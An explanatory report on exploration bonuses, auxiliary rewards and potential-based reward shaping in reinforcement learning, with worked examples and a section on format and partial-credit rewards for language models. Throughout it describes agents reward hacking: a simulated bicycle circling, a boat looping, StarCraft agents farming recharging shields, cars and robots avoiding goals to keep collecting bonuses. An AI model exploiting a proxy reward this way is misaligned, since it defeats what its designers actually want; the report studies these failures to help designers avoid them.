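# Exploration bonuses and auxiliary rewards as errors in a proxy reward

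## What gets added to a reward, and why

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The designer chooses the reward to stand for what the agent should achieve, such as winning a game or answering a question correctly.

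In practice, designers often also reward an agent for getting nearer to the goal, reaching unfamiliar places, varying its actions, or formatting an answer properly. Each of these added terms is called a bonus, or auxiliary reward, and the designer includes it to help learning, not because they value what it measures. The training algorithm uses only the sum of all the terms, so if collecting bonuses brings a larger sum than reaching the goal, a good learner will end up collecting bonuses.

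### A walk across a grid

One small task can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues placed an agent in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid, with a goal in the bottom right corner. The agent's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves up, down, left and right. It receives a positive reward (say 1) for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 10,000 moves.

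A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action in each state. "Go right as far as the wall, then down" is a policy, and so is "pick a direction at random". To compare policies one needs the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and that the distant future matters more as γ approaches 1. The grid experiment used γ = 0.99. The shortest route takes about forty moves, so its return is 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, while a route of two hundred moves has a return of about 0.14. Discounting therefore favours short routes without a separate reward term for speed. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every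 starting square.

Finding that policy is slow. An agent that moves at random needs about 3,000 moves on average to reach the opposite corner, and until then every move earns 0, so it learns nothing about which way to go. The agent learns little even from its first success. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained their agent with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that keeps, for every square and direction, an estimate of the return that will follow. After each move, the algorithm shifts the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next move. If all estimates start at zero, the first arrival at the goal changes only the estimate for the last move. A later visit can then change the estimate for the move before that, so information about the goal spreads back from the corner one step at a time, over many attempts.

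A reward of this sort is usually called sparse (it comes rarely) and delayed (it comes long after the actions that earned it). In bigger problems, learning takes an enormous amount of experience. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five, a system that played 180 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 for each day of training.

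Experimental psychologists had met the same difficulty with animals. B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement in the lever's direction, a procedure that psychologists call shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a household version, in which a dog earns a treat for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and at last for bringing them. A dog trainer, though, keeps changing the payments as the dog improves, and the slides question whether that is practical with robots. In reinforcement learning the designer commonly writes the extra payment into the reward once and leaves it there for the whole of training:

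proxy reward = task reward + λ × bonus

The designer picks the coefficient λ. The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. The true reward is what the designer wants, and it contains no bonus.

### The simulated bicycle

The best-known case of a bonus going wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a target.

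Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described for a Danish physics magazine the stage in which an agent learned only to balance. At each time step the agent received the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also shift its weight to one side. The only reward signal was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run the longest ride covered 7 metres, and on average an agent fell about 500 times before it could balance.

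Randløv blamed this slowness partly on how rarely the signal came. If the agent turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way, back again, and then falls, it is very hard to tell which turns caused the fall and which had been helping. Randløv also saw the appeal of such a bare signal, since the trainer doesn't need to know the right action in any situation, only which outcomes are good and which to avoid.

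Riding to a target is harder, because the agent has to balance while steering towards a particular place. The target was a kilometre away, and a bicycle that wanders at random will hardly ever get there. So Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments they "did not punish it for driving away from it", and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

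The bicycle earned reward on every lap but finished each one no closer to the target. For about half the circle it headed towards the target and was rewarded, and for the other half it headed away without a penalty. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable for a bicycle, so the agent had little reason to stop circling to avoid a fall. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that their reward function did in fact reward this behaviour. This is now called reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the true reward.

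They eventually got the bicycle to its target, using one neural network for balance and another for steering. The trajectories of Randløv's bicycle were later used for the cover design of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. Researchers still use bicycles as a test problem. Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, for example, have since trained a controller to follow a path using curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones.

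### The arithmetic of going in circles

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to a row of squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If a bonus of 3 is added for every step to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 on each round trip. With no limit on round trips, it can collect more reward this way than by going to the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step to the left would remove the gain, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses that follow this pattern never change which policies are optimal.

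Harutyunyan and colleagues made the same mistake on purpose in their grid, giving a reward of 1 for every move right or down. With γ at 0.99, moving back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares has a return of about 50, while walking straight to the goal has a return of about 34, including the reward for reaching it. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the agent's performance got worse with training because the agent took time to discover the loop. A designer who looked only at the early attempts would have had no reason to worry. DeepMind (2020) describes the same outcome in the video game Coast Runners, where the intended goal was to finish a boat race quickly, but a reward for hitting green blocks along the track made going in circles the best policy.

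A bonus can do harm without any loop. In another experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart and gets a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side to which the pole leans. Endless repetition does little damage there, since the task is to keep going for as long as possible. But an agent that holds the pole exactly upright has no lean to correct and earns no bonus, so perfect balance, which is optimal in the original task, stops being optimal once the bonus is added. The Brown slides describe another failure with the bicycle, in which the accumulated bonuses for balancing may outweigh the reward for arriving anywhere.

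### Four families of added terms

Designers write the oldest kind of auxiliary reward by hand, using what they know about the task. The rewards for steering toward a target and for correcting a pole's lean are examples. Some of these terms reward progress, while others penalize behavior that looks dangerous or clumsy. For instance, the designer of a racing controller might penalize large steering angles in the hope of smooth driving.

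A designer needs to know which way progress lies to write such a term, but not to write a novelty or curiosity bonus. In the simplest kind Yuan describes, the agent counts its visits to each state and gets a larger bonus for states it has visited less. On the grid, this draws it away from the squares near the start long before it has found the goal. Another kind trains a predictor alongside the agent and rewards the agent in proportion to the predictor's errors, on the assumption that what is hard to predict is unfamiliar. Bonuses that come from the agent's own experience in this way are called intrinsic motivation. Yuan objects that both kinds fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings, which leaves it without a lasting incentive to explore. But fading is useful to a designer who worries that a bonus will keep affecting the agent after it has served its purpose.

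Entropy bonuses reward an agent for varying its actions. The entropy of a policy in a given state is −Σ p log p, summed over all actions, where p is the probability of each action. An agent that always moves right from a certain square has entropy 0 there, and one that picks among the four directions with equal probability has the highest possible entropy, log 4, or about 1.39. The bonus makes the agent less likely to settle on the first route that works. It does not shrink as states become familiar, so it keeps rewarding randomness until the designer removes it.

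The newest family of added rewards is used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Here the state is the text so far, and each action adds another piece of a word. A tutorial by walkinglabs observes that an answer may be scored only after the whole text is finished, even though the mistake that spoiled it may be in the first sentence. Designers therefore add smaller rewards that are easier to earn. A model training on mathematics problems might earn 1 for a correct result and another 0.1, called a format reward, for writing the result between two agreed markers, where a checking program can find it. Designers may also give partial credit for completing part of a task, so that a program that passes six tests out of ten earns 0.6 instead of nothing.

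### Would the designer keep paying?

A reward with several terms may include both bonuses and terms that are part of the goal, such as a delivery robot's penalty for hitting pedestrians. A term is a bonus if the designer would not want the agent to keep receiving it once learning was finished. A designer would drop a reward for pointing a bicycle at the target once the agent had learned to cycle, but would keep the penalty for hitting pedestrians.

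Whether a term is an aid or part of the true reward depends on the designer's purpose, so the formula alone is not enough to decide. A reward for balancing expresses the whole goal when the task is to balance, but is only an aid when the task is to reach a place a kilometre away, even if the code is identical. The penalty for steering is an aid if the designer cares only about lap times. If the car has a passenger, the designer probably wants smooth driving for its own sake, and the penalty belongs in the true reward.

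Format rewards are particularly hard to classify. If other software will read the model's answers after training, the designer has a lasting reason to want the markers, because an answer in the wrong place is useless. That reason ends with training if the markers serve only the program that grades the training runs. Partial credit is also hard to classify, because a program that passes six out of ten tests may be a useful draft or worthless, depending on who needs it and for what. Even novelty can be a goal, for a robot whose job is to map unknown ground. In many projects the designer has probably never decided whether the added reward is a goal, since the agent trains the same way in either case.

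The rest of this report addresses two questions: when a bonus can change what the agent ends up doing rather than only how fast it gets there, and whether a harmful bonus is a different error from giving the right considerations the wrong weights. Klassen's row of squares shows why the answer to the second question is not obvious. The designer doesn't want steps to the right, whatever the bonus for them. But if that bonus falls below 2, every round trip reduces the total reward and going to the goal is optimal again, so the error looks like a weight set too high. A proxy can also be faulty because it uses different considerations in place of the right ones, or because it measures the right ones over too small a domain. A designer who mistakes one of these faults for another may spend a long time adjusting a coefficient when the term should be removed.

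## The potential-based guarantee

The repaired bonus from Klassen's row of squares, 3 for a step to the right and −3 for a step to the left, can also be written as a difference between two numbers. If the squares are numbered 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, the bonus for each step is the number of the square the agent enters minus the number of the square it leaves. These bonuses sum to zero over any trip that ends on the square where it began, however long the trip is.

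Ng and colleagues turned this bookkeeping into a general rule. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state according to how promising the designer thinks it is. Potential-based shaping then adds this term to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The name comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy in detail. Φ corresponds to height. A hiker who climbs from a valley to a hut gains the same height by every path, and gains none on a round trip. The factor γ has no counterpart in this example, but the formula must include it because a reward that comes one step later counts for less.

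### The two halves of the theorem

Policy invariance is the property that an added term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved two statements about it:

1. Suppose F has the form above for some Φ. Then, in every environment and for every task reward, the policies that are optimal with F added are exactly those that are optimal without it.
2. Suppose no Φ gives F that form. Then there exist an environment and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it.

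A designer can rely on the first statement without knowing how the environment works or having an accurate Φ. A potential that ranks the states backwards leaves the same policies optimal as a good one, though the agent may take far longer to find them. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in 2025, trace this statement to Porteus, who published a similar result in 1975 as "the transformation method". They call the second statement a partial converse because it rests on a strong assumption about the environment.

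### Why the added terms cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted in the usual way, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and with every later state, so the sum folds up like a telescope. After n steps only the two ends remain:

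γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these shrinks to zero as n grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every path, so it also holds on average when the environment is partly random.

A small example has two states, A and B, and a goal G. The agent starts at A and can move to B. From B, it can move to G or back to A. Reaching G earns 1 and ends the attempt, and γ is 0.9. The table compares the plain task with two variants, one that adds a bonus of 0.5 for each move closer to G and one that adds potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0.

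| | Task reward alone | With 0.5 per move closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Reward for B to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reward for B to G | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Return for going straight to G | 0.9 | 1.85 | 0.9 |
| Return for shuttling between A and B forever | 0 | about 2.63 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, going straight to G returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Shuttling earns 0.5 on every second move, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the agent does better by never reaching G.

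With shaping, the agent gets 0.45 for moving to B and loses 0.5 on its next move, whichever way it goes. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 0.45, so it exactly cancels the bonus. An agent that goes on to G has the 0.5 deducted from the 1 it earns there, and an agent that turns back gains nothing from the trip.

### Every policy keeps its rank

The cancellation applies to good and bad policies alike. If V(s) is the expected return of some policy from state s, its return with shaping is

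V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

In the table, the returns from A don't change, but only because Φ(A) is 0. From B, the return for going straight to G falls from 1 to 0.5, and the return for shuttling falls from 0 to −0.5. A poorly chosen potential shifts the returns further without changing their order. With Φ(A) = 2, which marks A as much more promising than B, going straight to G from A returns −1.1 and shuttling returns −2, so the difference is still 0.9. If the starting state is random, every policy's return falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over the possible starts.

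This is more than policy invariance requires, since a term could leave the best policy in place and reorder all the others. *Reward Shaping* points out that a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it. The shortfall is the same size in both cases, but its ratio to the best return changes, so a statement such as "this policy gets 95% of the maximum" can become false when a designer adds a potential.

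Ng and colleagues proved their result by a different argument, which Klassen reproduces and which gives the same conclusion for single actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. By the Bellman equation, it equals the expected value of the next reward plus γ times the best Q* in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(next state) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). That equation has only one solution, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the best return in the shaped task. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

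*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends both halves of the theorem to games with multiple agents, each with its own reward and its own potential. In these games, the shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

### Bonuses of any other form

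Proving the second half requires an environment in which the bonus changes which action is best. Lu and colleagues adapt the 1999 construction, which needs only three states. From the first state, one action leads straight to an end state and another leads there through a middle state. If F is not potential-based, they can choose the three states so that the bonuses along the two routes have different discounted sums. If the detour's sum is larger by Δ, they set the task reward to Δ/2 for the direct move and 0 for everything else. The direct move is then better by Δ/2 without the bonus, but the detour is better by Δ/2 with it.

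The bonus of 0.5 per move closer fails in this way too. Suppose the agent at A can either jump straight to G or walk there through B, with no way back from B. The jump earns one bonus, 0.5, and the walk earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so Δ is 0.45. If the task reward is 0.225 for the jump and nothing for the walk, the designer wants the jump, but the agent gets 0.725 for jumping and 0.95 for walking. No loop is possible here, and the bonus changes the optimal policy because two short moves earn more bonus than one long one.

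The second statement guarantees only that there exist environments where a term that isn't potential-based does harm, and the designer's environment may not be one of them. In the original A, B and G task, a bonus of 0.25 per move closer gives 1.375 for going straight to G and about 1.32 for shuttling, so the agent still goes to G. Shuttling earns more only when the bonus exceeds about 0.27. If the environment had no move from B back to A, a bonus of any size would be harmless. Ng and colleagues make this qualification in their abstract, writing that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment and its rewards).

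*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when a changed reward keeps the same optimal policies in a single known environment. It must be possible to assign each state a number Ψ that meets a condition on every action. The expected value of the new reward plus γ times the next state's Ψ must equal the current state's Ψ if the action was optimal before the change, and must be lower otherwise. The bonus of 0.25 meets this condition with Ψ(A) = 1.375, Ψ(B) = 1.25 and Ψ(G) = 0. At B, moving on to G gives 1.25, which equals Ψ(B), and turning back gives 0.9 × 1.375, or about 1.24, which is lower.

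Far more bonuses pass this test than have the potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), for example, presents a method that allows some terms no potential can express and still preserves the optimal policies. But the test is hard to use when designing a bonus, because applying it directly requires already knowing which actions are optimal, which is what the agent is being trained to learn.

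Designers usually have partial knowledge of the environment. The 1999 proof allows any state to follow any other, so it covers environments in which the agent teleports across the grid, which someone who builds a grid knows can't happen. Jenner and colleagues showed that ruling out impossible moves usually doesn't make more bonuses safe. They considered a designer who knows only which moves are impossible. Potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only added term that is safe for every task reward and every environment consistent with that knowledge, provided that wherever two different states could come next, the environment might offer the agent separate actions for reaching them.

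That result is strong largely because it holds for every task reward. In the A, B and G task, the bonus of 0.25 is safe when the goal is worth 1. If the goal is worth 0.5 on the same map, shuttling still returns about 1.32, more than the 0.925 from going straight to the goal. A designer who tunes a bonus until it is harmless therefore has to check it again whenever the task reward changes, which isn't necessary with potential-based shaping.

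### The assumptions

Φ must depend on the state alone and must stay fixed. The terms cancel because the number added when the agent enters a state is the number subtracted when it leaves. If the designer revises Φ in between, the two no longer match, so potentials that change over time need a separate theorem. If Φ also depends on the action, the sum still contains −Φ(s₀, a₀), where a₀ is the agent's first action. This term varies with a₀, so the agent has a reason to begin with whichever action has the lowest potential. The state must also contain everything that Φ depends on. A bonus for entering a square for the first time doesn't meet this condition on a grid where the state is only the agent's position, because the position doesn't record earlier visits.

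The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return. Parr (2024) notes in the Brown University slides *Shaping* that practitioners sometimes skip the discount and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). These additions still sum to zero around any loop, but the agent maximises a discounted sum. The undiscounted difference equals the correct shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(next state), so the agent receives a small extra reward for every visit to a promising state.

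With Φ(B) = 0.5, the extra reward for each arrival at B is too small to matter in the example. With Φ(B) = 3, it is 0.3. Going straight to G then returns 1.2, while shuttling returns about 1.58. With the same potential, the correct formula gives 0.9 for going straight to G and 0 for shuttling. Whether the omission does damage depends on how large Φ is compared with the task reward, which is the kind of tuning that the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

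The third requirement is that the final term of the sum, γⁿΦ(sₙ), must go to zero. In a task that never ends, this happens if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. An unbounded Φ can grow fast enough to cancel the discount. For example, suppose Φ is 1 on the first square of an endless row and grows by a factor of 1/γ with each square to the right. An agent that always moves right gets a shaping term of exactly zero at every step, while one that stays on the first square loses a discounted total of 1, so the shaping creates a preference for moving right. Most practical potentials are bounded, so this seldom causes trouble.

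For tasks that end, the guarantee requires an absorbing end state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward, and Φ must be zero there. Without discounting (γ = 1), Klassen adds the condition that every policy eventually reaches that state. If training stops an attempt at some other state, for example at a time limit, γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the return and can favour some policies over others.

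### Shaping as a choice of starting values

A term that changes no policy's rank must help in some other way, if it helps at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found out how for agents that keep their estimates in a table. The proof uses Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa. Write Q(s, a) for the table's entry for action a in state s. After a move that earns r and leads to s′, the algorithm makes the correction

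Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves.

Wiewiora compares a learner that starts with some table Q₀ and receives shaping terms with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount. The shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's update. The second learner's starting values add the same quantity, because γ max Q(s′, a′) contains an extra γΦ(s′) and −Q(s, a) contains an extra −Φ(s).

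Two moves in the A, B and G task show this, with a learning rate of 1 and Q₀ zero everywhere. When the shaped learner moves from A to B, its estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.45. When it turns back to A, its estimate for turning back changes from 0 to −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095. The unshaped learner starts with estimates of 0.5 for both actions at B. After the same moves, its estimate for moving from A to B has also risen from 0 to 0.45, and its estimate for turning back has fallen from 0.5 to 0.405, again a change of −0.095. Both learners now have a higher estimate for going on to G than for turning back, although neither has reached G. Without shaping or raised starting values, a learner's estimates would all still be zero after these two moves.

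The two learners also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. Φ(s) shifts all of those estimates by the same amount, so the differences between them are unchanged. This covers the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for an occasional random move, and the Boltzmann rule, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. According to Wiewiora, the result extends to Sarsa and similar algorithms.

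For these learners, potential-based shaping is a first guess about the value of each state. With enough experience of every state and action, and a suitably decreasing learning rate, Q-learning arrives at the same estimates from any starting table, which helps explain the guarantee. Shaping therefore gives the agent only a head start, because later experience overwrites the first guess. A designer can't use a fixed potential to keep pulling the agent towards something throughout training.

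Φ must be close to V*, the best return available from each state, to give the agent a good head start. In the example, V* is 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. With V* as the potential, the moves towards G earn 0 and turning back earns −0.19, so an agent that considers only its next reward already takes the right route. Computing V* exactly would mean solving the task first, so designers estimate it. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Their estimate was minus the distance to the goal in squares, divided by 0.8. For a pole on a cart, where the only task reward is a penalty for crashing, Parr suggests minus the angle between the pole and the vertical. The agent then gets evidence that tipping is bad long before the crash penalty has spread back through its value estimates. Perfect balance also stays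 optimal, which it did not under the bonus that Harutyunyan and colleagues tried for the same task.

Parr notes that a bad guess slows convergence and wastes exploration, but considers the damage limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. Wiewiora's result suggests the damage could be greater. If the starting estimates are too low, the first action that turns out better than expected looks better than everything untried, and the agent tends to repeat it. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, such learners may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach it even once. If the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than expected and the untried ones look better by comparison, so in environments without randomness the agent first reaches the goal in polynomial time. A potential that is too low could thus preserve the optimal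 policy in theory but keep the agent from finding it within any realistic amount of training.

For an agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends writing Φ into the starting values and leaving the reward alone. This is harder when there are too many states to list and a neural network produces the estimates, because the designer can't set the network's outputs one by one. The designer can still compute Φ for each state the agent visits and add the shaping term to the reward. The proof that the two methods are equivalent doesn't carry over directly, because it treats each table entry separately, and in a network correcting one estimate also changes others.

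## Hand-written progress terms and entropy bonuses

Most hand-written bonuses reward the agent for being in a certain state rather than for a change of state. For example, they give it a fixed amount at every step for keeping a car in the middle of its lane or a robot's torso upright. Practitioners call such rewards dense because the agent receives some reward at nearly every step. They are not differences of potentials, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. They mislead an agent mainly in two ways. The agent may find a loop that yields a net gain in reward each time it is repeated, or the bonuses may stop when the agent completes the task, so that finishing reduces its total reward.

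### Loops that pay

Suppose a loop takes n steps and brings the agent back to where it began. Let P be the discounted sum of everything the agent earns on one round, including task reward. Repeating the loop forever is worth

P + γⁿP + γ²ⁿP + … = P / (1 − γⁿ)

A loop does damage if repeating it earns the agent more discounted reward than doing the task. If each round takes ten steps and gains P, then with γ = 0.99 the total is about 10.5 times P, so a small gain per round can be enough.

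*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes an example from the video game StarCraft II. The designers of a test for teams of agents rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that recharge, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of destroying the units. The designers had rewarded damage without penalising recovery, much as Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded their bicycle for approaching the target without penalising it for riding away. The same repair would work here. If the potential were minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agents would lose the reward they had earned for removing a point whenever the enemy recovered it.

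The original reward has no such loop when enemies stay damaged. *AI Finds A Way* makes a similar point about the circling boat in Coast Runners, which relied on three targets that kept reappearing in a lagoon. The boat probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or if there had been no lagoon.

### Payments that stop at the goal

An agent can also lose its way while standing still. Suppose it is one step from a goal that pays R and ends the attempt, and it can collect c per step by staying where it is. Staying forever is worth c / (1 − γ), so it beats finishing whenever

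c > (1 − γ)R

With γ = 0.99, an agent gets a higher return by avoiding the goal and collecting the per-step bonus c forever whenever c exceeds a hundredth of the goal reward R. For example, a bonus of 0.02 per step for good posture has a discounted total of 2, while reaching the goal is worth only 1.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant bonus c at every step is harmless, because it is potential-based shaping with a potential of −c / (1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the end state must have a potential of zero, so correct shaping gives the agent a bonus of c / (1 − γ) for its last move, which compensates for the later bonuses it loses by finishing. A designer who gives only c at every step leaves out this larger final bonus.

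In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) produced this failure in Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on one of the slopes, but must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an attempt ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm that improves a policy through small, limited changes, and trained ten times with each version of the reward.

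One version gave the car a bonus at every step based on its current horizontal distance from the lowest point of the valley. This got the car further uphill early in training, but PPO eventually learned policies that avoided the flag and kept collecting the bonus. The bonus was 4 times the distance, so it exceeded the step penalty whenever the car was more than 0.25 units from the bottom. A car that stayed beyond that distance on average gained reward by continuing, and reaching the flag would have ended those gains. Lidayan and colleagues note that the outcome depends on the multiplier. If it were small enough to keep the total reward for every step below zero, the car would again do better by reaching the flag.

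With displacement as a potential, the bonus was safe but didn't help PPO learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car soon rolls back after climbing and loses the bonus it just gained. Displacement is also a poor estimate of a state's value in this task, since a car at the bottom of the valley may be stationary or moving fast enough to reach the flag.

The potential that worked was based on the car's maximum displacement across all of training so far. Rolling back doesn't lower this maximum, so the car could build momentum without a penalty. The valley has a finite width, so the maximum eventually stops rising. Lidayan and colleagues smoothed the maximum slightly, because the car sometimes sets a new one by luck before it can get that far reliably. When an attempt ended early, they also adjusted the final bonus to match what the agent would have received over the full 200 steps, so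 that finishing wasn't penalized. The car explored further, learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus, and did not learn to avoid the flag. Because the maximum depends on earlier attempts as well as the car's current state, this bonus needs a separate safety proof.

### Paying an agent to be random

Agents also receive entropy bonuses for each step. Many algorithms use entropy only when they update the policy, to discourage it from concentrating on one action in the current state. Others also add it to the reward, which makes the agent favour states where it can act randomly later. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) separated these two uses in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used robot-control algorithm that normally includes both.

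The simplest test was a row of five squares with an exit at the right-hand end. Each step before the exit gave a reward of −0.05. The action was a number between −1 and 1, and only the top tenth of that range moved the agent right. Choosing uniformly from the range has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. With a weight of 0.2, the entropy bonus was 0.14 per step, so the agent received a net reward of 0.09 for each step it stayed away from the exit.

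SAC with this fixed weight made almost no progress. When the algorithm could adjust the weight during training, it eventually reached the exit every time, but took longer than it did without entropy in the reward. Subtracting the average entropy bonus, so that the bonus averaged about zero, also solved the problem. In a version where the task continued after the agent reached the last square, all the variants did equally well, as expected from the lump-sum argument.

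A simulated two-legged robot avoided finishing in a more elaborate way. It could earn up to 300 for walking forward and lost 100 if it fell, which also ended the attempt. With entropy in the reward, it learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, where it couldn't fall and kept receiving the entropy bonus until time ran out. The algorithm was gradually reducing the bonus's weight, but the robot took a long time to recover even after the bonus had become very small. Designers therefore can't assume that a bonus is harmless just because it will fade.

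An entropy bonus can change the best behaviour even when no attempt ever ends. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull while the others gave nothing. The agent learned with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. It chose at random for the first 20 pulls, and its rate of random choices fell to 5% over the next 100. They added a bonus equal to 10 times the entropy of the last ten pulls and ran the training 32 times. The agent found the rewarding lever but kept switching away from it, which earned more reward in total, including the bonus, but less true reward than pulling that lever every time.

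After ten pulls of the right lever, the entropy is 0. Pulling a different lever once loses 10 in true reward, but adds about 3.3 to the bonus on that pull and on each of the next nine. Discounted at γ = 0.9, as in the experiment, those additions total about 21. If the agent spreads each set of ten pulls over ten different levers, including the right one, it averages 24 per pull, of which only 1 is true reward. A potential-based bonus for the number of different levers tried so far also made the agent try more levers than it did without a bonus, but that count stops rising, and the agent settled on the right lever. The entropy weight was high, so the experiment shows how the failure happens but not how often it occurs at the weights designers normally use.

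More realistic evidence comes from tasks that need precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) starts with a choice between two states. In the good state, actions within a narrow band, a tenth of the available range, earn 1 and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. With an entropy weight of 1, the best policy in the good state is worth about −0.6, because acting so precisely greatly reduces entropy. The bad state is worth about −0.3, because the agent can act randomly there without losing more. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO chose the good one.

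Zhang and colleagues then found that, in simulation, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. The algorithms differ in other ways too, so this alone doesn't show that entropy was responsible. But they also modified SAC to ignore entropy in states where it seriously distorted the value estimates, and this mostly corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor.

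In three other tasks, SAC did better than PPO. In one of them, the agent had to get round a wall to reach its goal, and SAC found the way round while PPO got stuck in front of the wall. The distortion that ruins a precise manoeuvre can also push an agent out of a poor habit. On four standard walking and running tasks, Yu and colleagues found that including entropy in the reward made little difference.

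### Reward functions for driving

Such terms are normal in research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 clearly included shaping and another two arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are reasonable habits in ordinary traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

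Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight identified which part of the reward was shaping and which was the true reward, or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these reported as a drawback that its cars didn't drive the best trajectories, partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

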